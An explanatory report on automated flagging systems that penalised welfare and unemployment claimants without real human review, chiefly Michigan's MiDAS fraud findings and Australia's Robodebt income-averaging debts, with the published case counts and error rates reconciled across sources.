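# Automated flags that penalised tens of thousands of people without human review

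## What counts as an automated penalty, and the main cases

An automated penalty is a loss that an authority imposes on someone because a computer marked them as suspect or non-compliant, before any official has examined the evidence. The loss may be a fraud finding, a debt, a fine or a stopped benefit payment. Since the early 2010s, several governments have penalised large numbers of people in this way, mostly in social security. The best-known example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government used it to assert unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. In the United States, Michigan's unemployment agency made fraud findings against tens of thousands of residents between 2013 and 2015, and later reversed most of those it reviewed.

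A flag is a mark that a computer puts on a person or a case. It is false if the person flagged did nothing wrong or was still entitled to the money. A human check means that someone with the power to drop the case examines the evidence before the penalty takes effect.

### From data to appeal

Most cases follow much the same sequence. An agency holds data about a person, and a rule or a match between two databases triggers a flag. The agency sends the person a notice with a deadline for reply. Once the deadline has passed, the penalty takes effect, the agency collects, and the person may appeal.

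Justice Murphy described each step of the Australian version in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia decision that approved a settlement reached earlier in the same class action. The system took pay records from the tax office, spread the recorded income evenly over the fortnights under review (income averaging), and compared the result with the income the person had reported at the time. It flagged any gap that suggested an overpayment, then automatically sent a letter asking the person to confirm or update the income figures by a set date. If the person didn't reply, or didn't provide enough information to explain the gap, the system treated the averaged figures as correct and sent a second letter, which stated a debt and told the person that they could ask for a review. The government could collect the debt by taking tax refunds or money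 from bank accounts.

A default finding is a decision made against someone because no answer arrived in time. It reverses the burden of proof, since the person has to disprove the flag without the agency having to prove anything. In Australia this was often difficult, and Justice Murphy noted that people struggled to produce payslips and bank statements from some years earlier.

The steps do not always come in this order. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, stopped Child Benefit payments when it wrote to parents asking for proof that they lived in the country, so the penalty came before the deadline to reply, according to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) by the National Audit Office, the public spending auditor. California's unemployment agency suspended 1.1 million claims in December 2020 without advance notice, according to *The 2022-23 Budget*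 by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's fiscal adviser. In principle, a suspension only stops payment while a question is open, whereas a cancellation ends the entitlement, but in the first weeks of either, a household living on the money goes without it.

An official would normally check a case at one of two points. The first is before the notice goes out, when the official can compare the flag with the agency's other records and drop it if it is weak. The second is after the deadline for a reply, when the official can ask why no reply came and whether the data justify a penalty without one. An appeal is a poor substitute for these checks, because it usually starts after the loss and helps only the few who ask. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that 4,955 fraud cases,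 about 7% of the total, went through appeals, while in the other 62,784 the person never appealed. When the agency reopened the cases without an appeal, it reversed roughly 70% of them, going by the rates it published.

### No check, a nominal review and a real check

In some cases, no person took part. Michigan's software followed logic trees, and a claimant's failure to return a questionnaire led to a fraud finding, according to a summary of the federal appeals ruling in the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The software resolved 40,195 of the reviewed cases by itself. A federal trial judge wrote in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order* that, by most accounts, the system "lacked human oversight" and gave the accused little or no notice.

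In a nominal review, a person takes part but does not examine the evidence, or lacks the time or information to disagree with the computer. Many of Michigan's other 22,589 reviewed cases probably fit this description. The computer started them and then referred them to an investigator, yet the agency later reversed 44% of the fraud findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), issued partway through that later review, attributes 72% of the reversals up to then to quarterly wages that the agency had averaged. Anyone who had checked which weeks the claimant actually worked would have seen the mistake.

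A 2024 pilot in Britain included a real human check. When travel data indicated that parents were abroad, experienced HMRC staff searched payroll records for signs that they were still working in the UK. Staff dropped 12% of the matches on that ground, and those families kept receiving Child Benefit. The check was far from perfect, as HMRC found only 61% of the claims it went on to question to be ineligible.

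People disagree about where a nominal review ends and a real check begins, partly because agencies describe their staff's work so vaguely. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) refers to "involvement by agency staff and contact with the claimant". Four months later the phrase was "some level of staff involvement". Neither phrase makes clear whether anyone opened the wage records.

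Michigan's officials pointed out that over a recent twelve months, administrative law judges had reversed or modified 41% of all the agency's decisions that came before them, often after hearing facts the agency had never received. That makes the 44% look less alarming, but people who appeal tend to have some reason to think they will win, and the 22,589 cases came from people who had not appealed. A reversal rate as high as that among appellants suggests that the investigators did little checking. Still, 44% is about half the 85% reversal rate for cases the computer resolved alone. The investigators may have caught some errors, or the computer may have sent them a different sort of case, but the published totals don't show which.

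Australia's Robodebt scheme is also hard to classify because human involvement changed over its life. Services Australia, which runs the country's welfare payments, lists several versions, starting with a manual process. The royal commission that investigated Robodebt found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" (quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, 2023), but that finding covers only the online phase that began in 2016.

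The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* distinguishes software that makes a decision from software that recommends one to a person, but this distinction doesn't establish whether the official who receives a recommendation has the time, records or authority to refuse it. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* describes many people who recognised Robodebt's flaws but did not challenge its outputs, and connects this with automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer over contrary evidence.

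### The cases and their numbers

The table sets out five episodes. In South Africa, the penalty was refusal of the Social Relief of Distress grant, a small monthly payment the government introduced during the pandemic. The High Court of South Africa (2025) held that the regulations placed barriers in the way of eligible applicants. Fasken's *Breaking Barriers* (2025), a law firm summary, lists database checks for income or other support among the invalid rules.

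| Place | Dates | What the system flagged | Penalty | Number affected | Human check before the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | October 2013 to August 2015 | Suspected unemployment fraud | Fraud finding with financial penalties | Michigan Talent Investment Agency: 49,910 people, not all of them wrongly accused | None in 40,195 cases; nominal or disputed in 22,589 |
| Australia (Robodebt) | July 2015 to November 2019 | Gaps between averaged and reported income | Debt | Federal Court of Australia: about 433,000 people | None in the online phase; varied in others |
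| California | December 2020 | Unemployment claims with a suspect "fraud score" | Suspension without notice | Legislative Analyst's Office: 1.1 million claims, at least 600,000 of them real | No record of one |
| South Africa | Grant from 2020; ruling in January 2025 | Signs of income or support in other databases | Refusal of the grant | No confirmed count of wrongful refusals | Unclear |
| Britain (Child Benefit) | August to October 2025 | Travel records suggesting residence abroad | Suspension | National Audit Office: 23,794 claimants, many of them eligible | Main staff check removed after the pilot |

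Similarly, the Indian state of Telangana stopped payments based on database matches. Moscow and New Zealand penalised people for a missing response, as did Australia's system for job seekers.

Figures for these cases often contradict each other, usually because they count different things. Michigan counted 67,739 cases, including appeals, but 49,910 people, because one person can have several cases. News reports mixed up the two. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on automated systems that went wrong, holds one article about "at least 20,000 cases" and another about at least 20,000 people. A later article reports more than 34,000 individuals, a figure that matches 85% of the 40,195 cases that the computer decided alone. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* puts the number of wrongly accused residents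 at approximately 40,000, which is close to the number of computer-only cases before subtracting the findings that the agency upheld.

Carr also repeats the most famous figure about Michigan, an error rate of 93%. It comes from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), a radio station's report on the state's first look at some of 53,633 flagged cases. The completed review found error rates of 85% for cases handled only by computer, 44% for those an investigator also handled, and about 70% overall. In most cases where the fraud finding was reversed, the claimant had still received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to defraud.

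In Australia the class action had about 648,000 members, compared with 433,000 people who had averaged debts. Some 202,000 members stood to get nothing from the 2021 settlement, because the government had ultimately worked out their debts from payslips, bank statements and other information they supplied. About 381,000 people lost money, fewer than had averaged debts, because the government never collected from everyone. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a figure of more than 500,000 victims, which matches none of the court's totals.

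California's totals depend on the date and on whether they count claims or people. The Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud* reported 1.4 million suspended claims, of which the state had sent 1.1 million for identity checks, and about 409,000 people who had passed by mid-February. The count of legitimate claimants later rose above 600,000. This is a minimum, because the statistics don't separate real claimants who gave up on the identity check from fraudsters who never tried it.

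Precision, the share of flags that are correct, also depends on which cases are counted. In the British pilot it was 54% of all the matches HMRC investigated but 61% of the enquiries it opened, because staff had already dropped 12% of the matches. For South Africa, nobody has the right denominator. Daily Maverick's *High court declares SRD grant regulations unconstitutional* (2025) gives the grant agency's figures of more than 17 million applicants and 8.5 million beneficiaries. The gap of about 8.5 million includes people who did not qualify, so it can't be read as the number of false flags.

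### Fixed rules and more capable systems

These systems had little in common with what people now call artificial intelligence. Michigan's software followed logic trees. Robodebt applied one calculation to everybody, and its coded rules stayed in place until a person changed them. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the royal commission's description of the system as "extremely rigid". Britain and South Africa used data matching, which meant comparing records about the same person from different databases and acting on the results. California's system is harder to classify because a contractor gave each claim a fraud score, which can come from fixed rules or a statistical model.

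The cases still matter to anyone who designs oversight for more capable systems, because much of the damage happened after the flag. An unopened letter, a short deadline, a default finding and an automatic deduction have the same effect whatever produced the flag. A better system would presumably raise fewer false flags, but it would still need a check. If Robodebt had been wrong about only one person in twenty, it would still have wrongly penalised more than 21,000 people.

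Fixed rules also repeat the same mistake in every similar case, which may make their errors easier to find than a learned model's. An official who worked through a few dozen Robodebt files by hand could have found the flaw in income averaging. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. An outsider can follow every branch of a logic tree. Publishing a learned model reveals much less about why it flagged a particular person, and its errors may follow no pattern that a small sample would expose, so catching them depends more on the person who examines the individual case. The older systems cannot show how often officials would overrule a machine that is usually right and gives fluent reasons.

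### Whose mistakes get counted

In every case in the table, a public body imposed the penalty, and other public institutions could hold it accountable for the result. Michigan widened its review after Sander Levin, a member of Congress, pressed for it. Australia had a class action and then a royal commission, and Britain's spending auditor could examine HMRC's process from the inside.

Online platforms also suspend accounts in bulk on automated flags, and for someone who sells goods through an account, losing it can be as serious as having a benefit stopped. Outsiders rarely get to audit those decisions case by case. None of the official counts above covers a platform, and it is unclear whether any independent auditor has counted the wrongful bans in a mass suspension. The error rates of welfare agencies are therefore little help in judging whether platforms make more or fewer mistakes.

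Inquiries tend to follow complaints, so the public record mostly covers systems that failed badly and leaves out those that worked tolerably or failed with little notice. For that reason, nobody can use the five notorious cases to calculate how often automated penalties go wrong in general. The counts exist only where somebody forced an agency to reopen closed files, including those of people who had never objected.

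## Michigan: unanswered questionnaires treated as unemployment fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) on 1 October 2013 to handle unemployment claims. For its first 22 months, the software also searched claims for signs of fraud, decided whether claimants had committed it, calculated penalties and began collecting the money. The agency turned off the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after staff told the director that the system was producing too many, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*.

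A judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC and CSG Government*. The system's logic trees were chains of if-then rules that the agency wrote and a contractor, FAST Enterprises, coded.

Under Michigan law, fraud requires an intentional and material misrepresentation or omission that caused an overpayment. MiDAS could produce some evidence of an overpayment by comparing wage records, but it could not establish intent. The agency's rules instead inferred intent from a missed questionnaire deadline or a tick in the wrong box.

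### Why the state automated

The agency was in poor financial shape when the project began, and its mainframe was about 30 years old. Unemployment in Michigan had peaked at 15.3%, and in 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to Carr. The state's auditor general had also found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years.

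The contract for the new system listed better customer service, less manual work, more accurate data, lower costs and fraud detection, according to Metro Times' *Criminalizing the unemployed* (2015). Much of the saving was to come from staff cuts. Charette, in *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System*, puts the planned reduction at more than 400 workers, about a third of the agency. The cuts came as the system launched, while the agency still had a large backlog of claims from the recession.

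The US Department of Labor estimated that Michigan overpaid about $266 million in unemployment benefits in 2009, or 7.2% of the $3.7 billion it spent. Estimates of how much of this was fraud differed. A Michigan Chamber of Commerce representative told legislators that about $143 million had gone to people who were working while fraudulently collecting benefits. The House Fiscal Agency, the legislature's nonpartisan budget office, put fraud at $25.9 million. If the lower figure is right, about 90% of the money was overpaid for other reasons, and a system that treated overpayments as probable fraud would usually be wrong.

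CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consultancy that helped to plan and manage the project, advised the agency to reverse a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought such findings too punitive. Michigan's penalties were so large that this hesitation probably did some good.

CSG proposed that MiDAS recommend a result and an examiner review it. The examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree but not to agree, so even this proposal made it easier to accept the software's result. The agency, which had the final say on policy, left the examiner out in many cases.

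### From wage records to a flag

Claimants reported to the agency every two weeks, by phone or through an online account. Employers separately reported what they had paid each worker in the quarter, and why a worker had left. MiDAS matched the two sets of records by Social Security number. It flagged a case as potentially fraudulent if an employer had paid someone in the same quarter that the person received unemployment benefits, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*.

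That overlap is weak evidence of fraud on its own. A quarter has 13 weeks, and a person can work for six of them, lose the job and properly claim benefits for the other seven. The agency therefore asked employers to break the wages down by week. When an employer didn't, MiDAS divided the quarterly total equally among all 13 weeks, so anyone who had claimed benefits during the quarter appeared to have been working at the time. The agency called this income spreading, and Australia later used the same method under the name income averaging.

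A contract IT worker whom Metro Times calls Sue began a job on 14 February 2014. The system spread her first-quarter pay over all 13 weeks of the quarter, so the state's records showed her earning from the start of January. The agency demanded about $2,200 in benefits and $9,000 in penalties. At the hearing, her employer's representative confirmed there was no record of her working before 14 February, and the judge dismissed the fraud claim.

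The notice sent to Khadija Cole, one of five people who sued over the system, also shows the arithmetic. According to the notice, she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of the 13 weeks to 28 June 2014, and the agency had overpaid her by $362 each week. The overpayments came to $4,706, and a fourfold penalty added $18,824. Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy, so her case can't be counted as a proven false flag. But identical wages for 13 weeks should have prompted someone to ask whether the figures came from payslips or from dividing a total evenly across the weeks.

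The problem remained even when employers provided better data. In an invented example, a part-time worker earns $450 one week and $150 the next. Her payslip shows $600 for the fortnight. She has to report weekly amounts, so she halves the total and enters $300 for each week. When asked for a breakdown, her employer gives the actual figures. The totals match, but she appears to have hidden $150 in the first week.

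Suppose the agency calculates that it overpaid her by $75 for that week. If she misses the questionnaire, the agency treats the mismatch as intentional fraud and adds a $150 penalty to the $75. If the same thing happens in eight fortnights, the overpayment reaches $600 and the penalty rate doubles to four times the overpayment, so she owes $3,000 although she reported every dollar she earned. This assumes that nobody offsets the overpayment in the first week of each fortnight with the benefit she lost in the second. An official who had both reports could add up the two weeks and see what had happened.

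### A form that asked for an admission

After raising a flag, MiDAS sent out a questionnaire called Form 1713. It asked whether the claimant had intentionally provided false information to obtain benefits, and then: "Why do you believe you were entitled to benefits?" The second question came with eight possible answers:

1. The claimant needed the money.
2. The pay had not arrived when the claimant reported for benefits.
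3. The claimant had reported net pay instead of gross pay.
4. The claimant had not understood how to report earnings or the reason for leaving a job.
5. The claimant thought the employer had reported the earnings.
6. Someone else had reported for the claimant.
7. Someone else had filed the claim.
8. Other.

Answers 1, 6 and 7 led automatically to a finding of intentional fraud, even if the claimant had just denied any intention to deceive. An unemployed person asked why she thought she was entitled to benefits could easily answer that she needed the money, which is true of being out of work and isn't evidence that she lied. The answers about someone else could fit a person whose daughter had helped with the website, or a victim of identity theft.

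The new form also did not tell claimants what the agency suspected or warn them that failing to respond would lead to a fraud finding. The previous questionnaire had included that warning and some facts about the allegation. CSG had advised the agency to offer fewer answers that led to an innocent explanation, such as a mistake, but also to mention fraud in the title and state the sums at stake. The agency adopted multiple-choice answers that the software could process and left out the clearer wording.

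The appeals judges in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (FindLaw) pointed out that claimants could attach a statement and evidence. This gave claimants a real chance to respond if they already knew what the dispute was about. But a person who had divided her fortnightly wage in half would have had to guess that this was the problem before she could explain it.

### How the questionnaire went astray

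Claimants who had opted to go paperless had ten days to answer the questionnaire. MiDAS posted it to their online account and sent a generic email that asked them to check the account but didn't mention fraud or eligibility. Everyone else had 14 days to answer a letter sent to their last address on file.

MiDAS contacted people through their benefits accounts and by post. Both methods worked badly because the system reviewed claims going back six years. Many of the people it flagged had found work and had no reason to open an old benefits account, and others had moved. The post office regularly returned letters to the agency, which did not mark the addresses as out of date, and MiDAS kept sending letters to them.

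In October 2014, the agency sent Michelle Davison a questionnaire at an address in Flint. It sent another notice there two weeks later, which came back undelivered. In late December she called the agency and gave her new address, a homeless shelter, but it did not send the questionnaire again. In January it found her guilty of fraud and charged her $6,222 for the overpayment and a $740 penalty. Davison said she learned of the finding only when the agency took her federal tax refund. She won a late appeal in 2017.

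The records don't support every claimant who said the agency had not informed them. Someone had opened Davison's online account frequently, and she admitted that she didn't check her mail consistently. Patti Jo Cahoo, whose benefits had ended nearly a year before her questionnaire arrived, said she had been unaware of it, but someone opened her account 22 times before the fraud finding, and she admitted deleting the agency's emails. Some people probably missed the deadline through carelessness. The rule treated this as conclusive evidence of fraud, although carelessness about an email is poor evidence that someone lied to get benefits a year earlier.

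### From the default finding to the pay packet

When the deadline passed without a reply, MiDAS recorded, usually at night, that the claimant had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. The US Department of Labor reviewed a selection of intentional misrepresentation cases and found that most had arisen from unreturned questionnaires.

The system then issued three documents. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid, for example because the claimant had left a job voluntarily. Another said that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency, without giving reasons, and ended any current benefits. These two notices had the same title and form number but often different case numbers, and neither mentioned the other. The third document listed the overpayments, the penalty and the interest, which accrued at 1% a month.

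The penalty was twice the overpayment for sums under $500, and four times the overpayment for larger sums or a repeated offence. Cahoo owed $28,380 in penalties on an overpayment of $7,095. Kohl, in *Automated Stategraft*, describes the 400% rate as by far the highest in the country. State law set this rate, which applied whether a person or a computer had found the fraud, but it greatly raised the cost of every false finding.

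A claimant had 30 days to appeal. Many people learned of the fraud finding only after that deadline, and the notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause. If no appeal arrived, MiDAS issued a demand for payment. It then instructed the federal and state tax authorities to intercept the claimant's refunds, and if those did not cover the debt, the agency took money from wages. It collected $5,983.71 from Kristen Mendyk, another of the people who sued, in a little over two years.

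Steve Gray, an advocate for claimants, told Michigan Public (2015) that some clients received demands for money without ever having received the findings behind them. Others did not get the demand either, and learned of the debt only when money was taken from their wages or tax refund.

Calling the agency was not much use at this point. The head of its overpayment collection unit, Debra Singleton, testified that she had no power to stop collection. Her staff told callers who wanted to discuss the fraud finding to hang up and dial customer service, because agency policy did not allow transfers between its toll-free numbers.

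The federal appeals judges viewed the process more favourably, at least for the four people whose claims they considered. None of the four lost a benefit they were receiving at the time, and the agency took their money months or years after sending the notices. In between, each had the right to a redetermination, a hearing and several further appeals. This is a fair point about people who received the notices, but it doesn't help those whose letters went to an old address, since the 30 days ran whether or not the letter arrived.

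### The growth of the penalty fund

Penalties and interest went into a separate fund, which grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to House Fiscal Agency findings reported in MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). Michigan Public put the fund at about $155 million in 2016, up from a little over $3 million in 2011. In 2016 the legislature used $10 million from the fund to help balance the state budget.

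Critics often attribute this growth to MiDAS, which very likely caused a large part of it, but the published totals don't separate its effect from other causes. Charette writes that the agency's money rose from around $3 million to more than $69 million in little more than a year after the launch. The two longer comparisons, however, start in or around 2011, about two years before MiDAS began, and in September 2011 the state bought temporary software to detect and recover money owed. The fund also includes payments by people who did commit fraud.

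Refunds roughly indicate how much money came from findings that the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later withdrew. In August 2017 the agency was refunding $20.8 million, some of it from outside the penalty fund. That was much less than the penalty fund's growth, partly because the agency had billed many people without collecting anything. The agency reported that, partway through its second review, only 13% of the reversed cases involved a refund.

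Carr lists raising revenue among the aims of automating, alongside efficiency and reducing fraud, but the agency's stated reasons did not include income from penalties. Both accounts could be true, because an agency that had failed to collect penalties for years would expect more money once it started collecting them.

### Records that MiDAS could not read

Some claimants had already given the agency the information that would have cleared them. The Detroit Free Press obtained judges' decisions and internal records suggesting that data had not transferred correctly from the old mainframe to MiDAS. Its investigation appears in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

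Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, quit his job in August 2013 and told the agency that he had quit. It denied him benefits, as it normally does when someone quits. MiDAS later produced a fraud finding against him, which makes sense only if his report was missing from the data. The agency's representative conceded at the hearing that he had committed no fraud. The judge blamed a glitch in the new system.

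Paper forms caused a similar problem after the launch, when claimants could evidently answer the agency and still have the software proceed as if they had not. Nathan Gazza faxed a form to the agency, which stored it in a system called FileNet. MiDAS could not read scanned documents in FileNet, so it never processed his information. A judge reversed the fraud finding in January 2015.

Well before that, in May 2014, CSG had reported that the original documents for some transferred cases were often no longer available. In September it wrote that the scanning software was not fully integrated with MiDAS, and that cases from the old system accounted for 33% of the agency's workload.

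The agency neither confirmed nor denied the fault, and nobody has published a count of the findings it affected. The agency's list of reasons for reversals has no category for lost or unreadable records, but the agency attributed 7.5% of the reversals to information it had on file but had received after the original decision. The list covers only cases in which staff took part, and a person may have been able to find a scanned fax that the software could not read. Missing data probably explains some of the errors in the cases MiDAS decided alone. Income averaging and missed deadlines would have produced many false findings even with perfect records.

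### Two reviews and their error rates

Disputed cases gave an early sign of the error rate. In August 2015 the agency withdrew 8,500 of them from the hearing queue and gave them to its own staff to review. By the following month, staff had checked 7,328 and upheld the fraud finding in 582, about 8%, according to the local television station FOX 17 (2015).

In 2016 the agency and the US Department of Labor carried out the first formal review, which covered 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone and included people who had not complained. The agency found no fraud in 20,965 of the cases, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reported that 2,571 people were due refunds totalling $5.4 million.

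The second review covered cases that the computer had flagged but staff had also worked on. Reviewers asked whether the agency had overpaid the claimant and, if so, whether the claimant had attempted fraud. By May 2017 they had completed 14,454 cases and reversed 47.5% of them. The final reversal rate, published that August, was 44%.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's figure for cases with staff involvement fell from 30,000 in January 2017 to about 28,000 in May and 22,589 in the final count. The computer-only group grew from 22,427 cases in the first review to 40,195, and its error rate fell from 93% to 85%. The agency did not explain these changes. It may have reclassified some cases and found others that it had missed. If the larger group includes all of the original 22,427 cases, about 74% of those added later were reversed.

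Error rates for the same system with and without human involvement are rarely available. Here the rate was 85% without it and 44% with it, but that doesn't mean that involving a person halved the errors.

The agency did not assign cases to the two routes at random, so the two groups probably contained different kinds of people and disputes. Staff tended to get involved when a case included paper, because someone had to enter a posted reply by hand or open a case when an employer objected by letter. If a case involved no paper and the claimant never replied, the claimant could be flagged and found to have committed fraud without anyone looking at the file.

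The rules of the review also affected the rates. Reviewers overturned every fraud finding that rested on a failure to respond. They also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer provided weekly figures, which the agency often had difficulty obtaining. These rules were reasonable because the state had to prove its accusations, but a reversal shows only that the agency could not support its finding, and some of the people cleared may have lied. If missed deadlines were as common as the Labor Department's reviewers found, automatically reversing those cases would alone account for much of the 85%.

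The agency's definition of human involvement is also unclear. It once estimated that only about 14.8% of all findings might have been decided automatically. By its final count, the computer had decided 40,195 of 67,739 cases (59%). The two figures must be based on different definitions.

MiDAS logged each stage of a case under the name of the employee who moved it forward, or as "batch" if the software did. In Hyon Pak's case, an employee entered his old questionnaire answers and opened the file. About four hours later, its status changed from awaiting a decision to closed, and MiDAS logged the change as "batch". But another employee swore that she had decided the case herself, and a third testified that she could see no evidence of an automatic decision.

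Davison's file named employees at almost every stage, so the decision would count as human by any definition. The examiner said he had used the information available at the time, and his manager had approved the result. But that information did not include an answer from Davison, because the questionnaire had gone to the wrong address.

Staff who decided cases used the same logic trees as the software, and those trees required a fraud finding if the claimant had not responded. An employee who followed them would make the same errors as the software. The 44% error rate therefore mostly measures the results of nominal review. Michigan's figures are of little use for estimating how many errors staff would have caught if the agency had let them ignore the trees, call claimants and look at payslips.

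### Reconciling the published totals

The number of cases has been confused with the number of people, the agency's count of cases kept changing, and some writers treated everyone under review as wrongly accused.

| Published figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 53,633 cases | Fraud cases that the system flagged, as counted in 2016 | Michigan Public |
| About 50,000 cases and 40,000 people | Everyone under review in early 2017 | Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency |
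| More than 60,000 determinations | Fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 | Kohl |
| 62,784 cases | Findings that nobody had appealed, final count | Michigan Talent Investment Agency |
| 67,740 "individuals" | Entries in a spreadsheet that the state gave the court | U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan |

The figure of 53,633 cases was an early total. Subtracting the 22,427 cases in the first review leaves 31,206, which explains why some early reports said the second review covered about 31,000. The final count of 67,739, which includes appeals, is one fewer than the number of "individuals" in the court's opinion, so the spreadsheet almost certainly listed cases rather than individuals.

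In February 2017 the state was reviewing about 50,000 cases affecting about 40,000 residents, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Nobody yet knew how many of them it had wrongly accused, but Kohl gives 40,000 as the number of people wrongly accused. Kohl also applies the 93% error rate to all of the more than 60,000 determinations, which would mean at least 55,800 false findings. The completed review reversed 43,928, as MIRS News Service reported.

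The state never said how many people those 43,928 cases represented. Its final review covered 49,910 people. If fraud findings were reversed for the same share of people as of cases, about 35,000 people had one reversed. The number could be somewhat higher or lower, because people with several cases may have won only some of them.

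## Australia: welfare debts calculated from averaged income

Robodebt averaged wages as Michigan's software did, but over longer periods, often a full year of 26 fortnights. The Australian government used the results to claim money back. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink offices and later became Services Australia, only had to conclude that it had overpaid people, not that they had lied.

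Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's benefit depends on what they earned in each fortnight. Recipients declare their earnings every fortnight and the payment falls as earnings rise, so someone who loses a job in March gets help in March, whatever they earned in earlier months.

The tax office's records are much coarser. They show what an employer paid a person over a period the employer stated, which could be the whole financial year. A record of A$26,000 for the year fits someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight or someone who worked full time for six months and then had no job. To tell whether a benefit was too high, somebody has to find out when the person earned the money.

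### What compliance officers used to do

Before 2015, compliance officers investigated discrepancies between the department's files and tax data. The department had compared the two since 1991, according to *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a paper by Meers, Durvasula and other staff of the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. The department had the resources to investigate about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and it picked the files with the largest gaps and the strongest signs of overpayment.

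The officer checked the file and asked the person for payslips or other proof. If the person sent nothing, or the documents weren't enough, the officer generally used legal powers to get payroll records for each fortnight from the employer, then typed the figures into a debt calculator. The department's guidelines allowed officers to average income only "if every possible means of obtaining the actual income information has been attempted", and warned that the resulting debt could be too high or too low for anyone whose earnings varied.

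Writing to the employer helped most when the person did not reply. An officer could still clear someone who had moved house or thrown away their payslips, because the employer had the same figures.

Robodebt dropped this step. The royal commission described the changes in an overview of the scheme, available in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The tax office's figure became the main evidence of a person's earnings, and the department could raise a debt from it without confirmation from the employer or the recipient. The software averaged the total unless the recipient supplied better figures and the department accepted them. The department also began reviewing several past years at once instead of one at a time.

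Meers and colleagues defended part of this, arguing that the department had not changed its method of calculating a debt and that the debts were accurate on the information it had when it made each decision. Their office had reached this view in a 2017 investigation, during which a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The calculator did stay the same, but the department could have got better information by writing to the employer. It also already held the earnings that the person had declared for each fortnight at the time, which were better evidence than an average. An annual total can suggest that some of those declarations were wrong but can't show which ones, so it is a reason to make enquiries but a poor substitute for their results.

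### The savings case

The department stopped contacting employers mainly to save money. In its 2015 budget, the government expected a package called Strengthening the Integrity of Welfare Payments to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by matching income data. Scott Morrison, then social services minister, had said in an interview that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The department put the idea to him on 12 February 2015. A cabinet committee approved it on 25 March, although months earlier lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had doubted that averaging was lawful.

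Comparing the two sets of records had identified 866,857 possible overpayments for the three financial years to June 2013. At the old rate of 20,000 a year, officers would have needed more than 43 years to review them. The department expected gross savings of A$1.1 billion from these reviews, or about A$1,270 per case. Writing to an employer, waiting for a reply and entering a year of payroll data would have cost much of that amount. Meers and colleagues call the choice of averages over verified earnings "fundamental to the efficiency and scale of the system", because officers did not have to obtain payroll data by hand.

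The royal commission pointed out two weaknesses in the estimate. A discrepancy is not necessarily an overpayment, and officers had already reviewed about 20,000 files for each of those years, starting with the worst, so they had probably found most of the money. The hundreds of thousands of remaining cases had looked less promising and needed more careful checking than the earlier ones, but they were checked less carefully.

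Ministers also presented the budget package as a crackdown on cheats. Another measure in the package brought in federal police officers to pursue welfare fraud. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the commissioner found from the evidence before her that welfare fraud was minuscule.

### Four versions of one rule

Services Australia names four versions of the scheme: the PAYG Manual Intervention Process, the Online Compliance Intervention, Employment Income Confirmation, and Check and Update Past Income. Under PAYG (pay as you go), employers withhold tax from wages and report the totals.

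The scheme began with pilots and a manual version in 2015. Staff handled the cases, but like the Michigan examiners, they applied a fixed rule. If a person did not reply, staff raised a debt from the tax data. The department had therefore dropped the most valuable part of the old check before it automated anything.

Only about 40% of the people in the pilots made contact. According to the commission's report, excerpted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the other 60% of reviews at full scale would end in debts that were probably inaccurate because they were calculated from averaged income. With 866,857 reviews planned, that would be about 520,000 debts. The department went ahead without properly evaluating either the pilots or the manual version.

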